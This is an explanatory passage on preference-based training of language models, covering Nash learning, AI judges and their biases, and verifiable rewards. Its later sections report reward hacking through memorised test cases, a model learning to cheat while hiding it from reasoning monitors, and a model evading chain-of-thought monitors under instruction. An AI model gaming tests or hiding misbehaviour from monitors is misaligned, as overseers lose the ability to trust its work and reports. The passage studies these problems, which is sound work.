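In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) drop the Bradley-Terry assumption. They replace the reward model, which scores one reply at a time, with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two replies and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They aim to find a von Neumann winner.

They illustrate the difference with three groups of people and three replies. The first group prefers reply 2 to reply 1, the second prefers reply 1 to reply 3, and the third prefers reply 3 to reply 2. Each group is indifferent between the two replies in any other pair.

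| Share of each group | Choice that maximises the fitted reward | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | Always reply 1 | Replies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | Always reply 2 | Replies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 30%, 30% and 40% |

A small change in the population switches the reward-based choice completely, while the mixture changes gradually. Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. But the comparison leaves out the usual penalty for departing from a reference policy. In the first row, the fitted rewards of replies 1 and 2 differ by only about 0.07. With this penalty at λ = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each reply equally often, the reward-based policy would choose reply 1 about 34% of the time and reply 2 about 32%. The mixture also gives everyone a random reply rather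 than trying to match replies to groups.

Nash learning also penalizes each player in the game for moving away from the reference policy, and as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the game then has exactly one equilibrium. In Nash-MD, the algorithm by Munos and colleagues, the current policy generates one reply and a mixture of the current and initial policies generates the other. The reward is the probability that the first reply is preferred. In theory, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, so developers don't have to store and average all the earlier ones, which would take a lot of memory for a large model.

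According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, methods of this kind consistently outperform reward maximisation when a system interacts with a user over a few steps. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarisation, using the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. They also suggest building a first version of the preference model by asking a language model to choose between two replies, then correcting that version with human labels.

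### Language models as judges

A language model can also be the oracle during training. Developers give it the prompt, one or two replies and instructions for judging them. The instructions may be general principles or a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge scores separately. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which people wrote only a rubric for qualities such as harmlessness, and a language model generated the preference labels.

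Using an AI judge brings training closer to the formalism in one respect, because the judge is cheap enough to label new replies throughout training and the program doesn't have to rely on a fixed set of old labels. But the labels now depend on the judge's standards, which may differ from those of the people it replaces. A judge using a rubric also usually gives each reply a score, which looks like an observed reward even though the quality people care about is still hidden.

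Some principles are hard to turn into scores, such as the hard constraints in the written constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. The models must follow these constraints even when they view them as unethical, and Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first Claude model to criticise this rule. A constraint that applies whatever the benefits is like the dispatcher's tie-breaking rule about broken parcels, so a judge that gives ordinary scores can only approximate it.

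AI judges can agree closely with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in general chat, though agreement varies with the task and people's expertise. In *SecRespond* (2026), three judges from different model families graded AI agents responding to computer break-ins. On 60 randomly chosen rubric items, their scores had a weighted kappa of 0.94 with a security expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, and none gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. This agreement is strong, but it was measured against one expert on a task with detailed criteria.

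Judges have shown much more bias elsewhere. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment, covering 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which language models favoured job applications written by a model from their own family. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% and did not depend on the applications' quality. The criteria may explain the difference from *SecRespond*, since it is easier to check whether an agent removed an intruder's access than whether an application is persuasive.

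High agreement can also hide consistent differences in scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which language models graded essays lower than people did and penalised minor errors that people largely ignored. Taking one point off every reply to a prompt does no harm in training, but if a judge penalises small errors too heavily, the policy will learn to avoid them at the expense of something people value more.

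A judge's self-preference can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose a plain reply is better than a polished one by 0.5, but the judge adds 1 to the polished reply because it resembles the judge's own writing. With Bradley-Terry noise and β = 1, the judge will prefer the polished reply 62% of the time. Position bias is easier to deal with, since the program can randomise the order of the replies or have the judge score each one separately.

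Repeating a query doesn't reveal a judge's biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. It also cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different families can agree with human ratings more closely than one large judge does, perhaps because their errors partly cancel.

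*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 13 of 49 studies tested their LLM judges for bias, and only one looked at race, gender or socioeconomic status. The median study involved two human evaluators. Even a thorough check on ordinary replies may not be enough for training, because the policy can learn to produce unusual replies that mislead the judge.

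### When a program can check the answer

Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent then observes a reward, so the problem is an ordinary MDP outside the preference-based setting and no longer needs a response model.

But the check may be only a proxy for what people want. Suppose a customer needs code that calculates delivery charges for any parcel, and the tests cover ten parcels. Code that just stores the ten correct charges gets the full reward but fails on an eleventh parcel. Getting a high reward in an unintended way like this is called reward hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI listed it among the misaligned behaviours that concern the company as models become more capable. Preference labels were meant to avoid the difficulty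 of writing down a good reward, but people face that difficulty again when they write the tests.

A correct reward can also leave the agent's goal uncertain. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to distinguish the two goals.

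### What the grader sees

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the MDP over tokens, these steps are actions like any others, so a grader that sees the full trajectory would read them. Developers now often try to keep graders from doing so. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

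This is because developers also use the reasoning as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of harmful behaviour. If a grader lowered the reward whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes this direct incentive, but an answer reached by cheating can then earn the full reward if it looks correct. The same guidelines therefore recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and using live monitoring to detect misaligned actions.

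Keeping the chain of thought separate from the reward function has proved difficult in practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, by Redwood Research, describes a technical error that, by Anthropic's account, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

Reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating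 information in it. If the flags depended partly on the reasoning, some of the reduction could come from misbehaviour being harder to see. However, OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, and the evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed it to do so.
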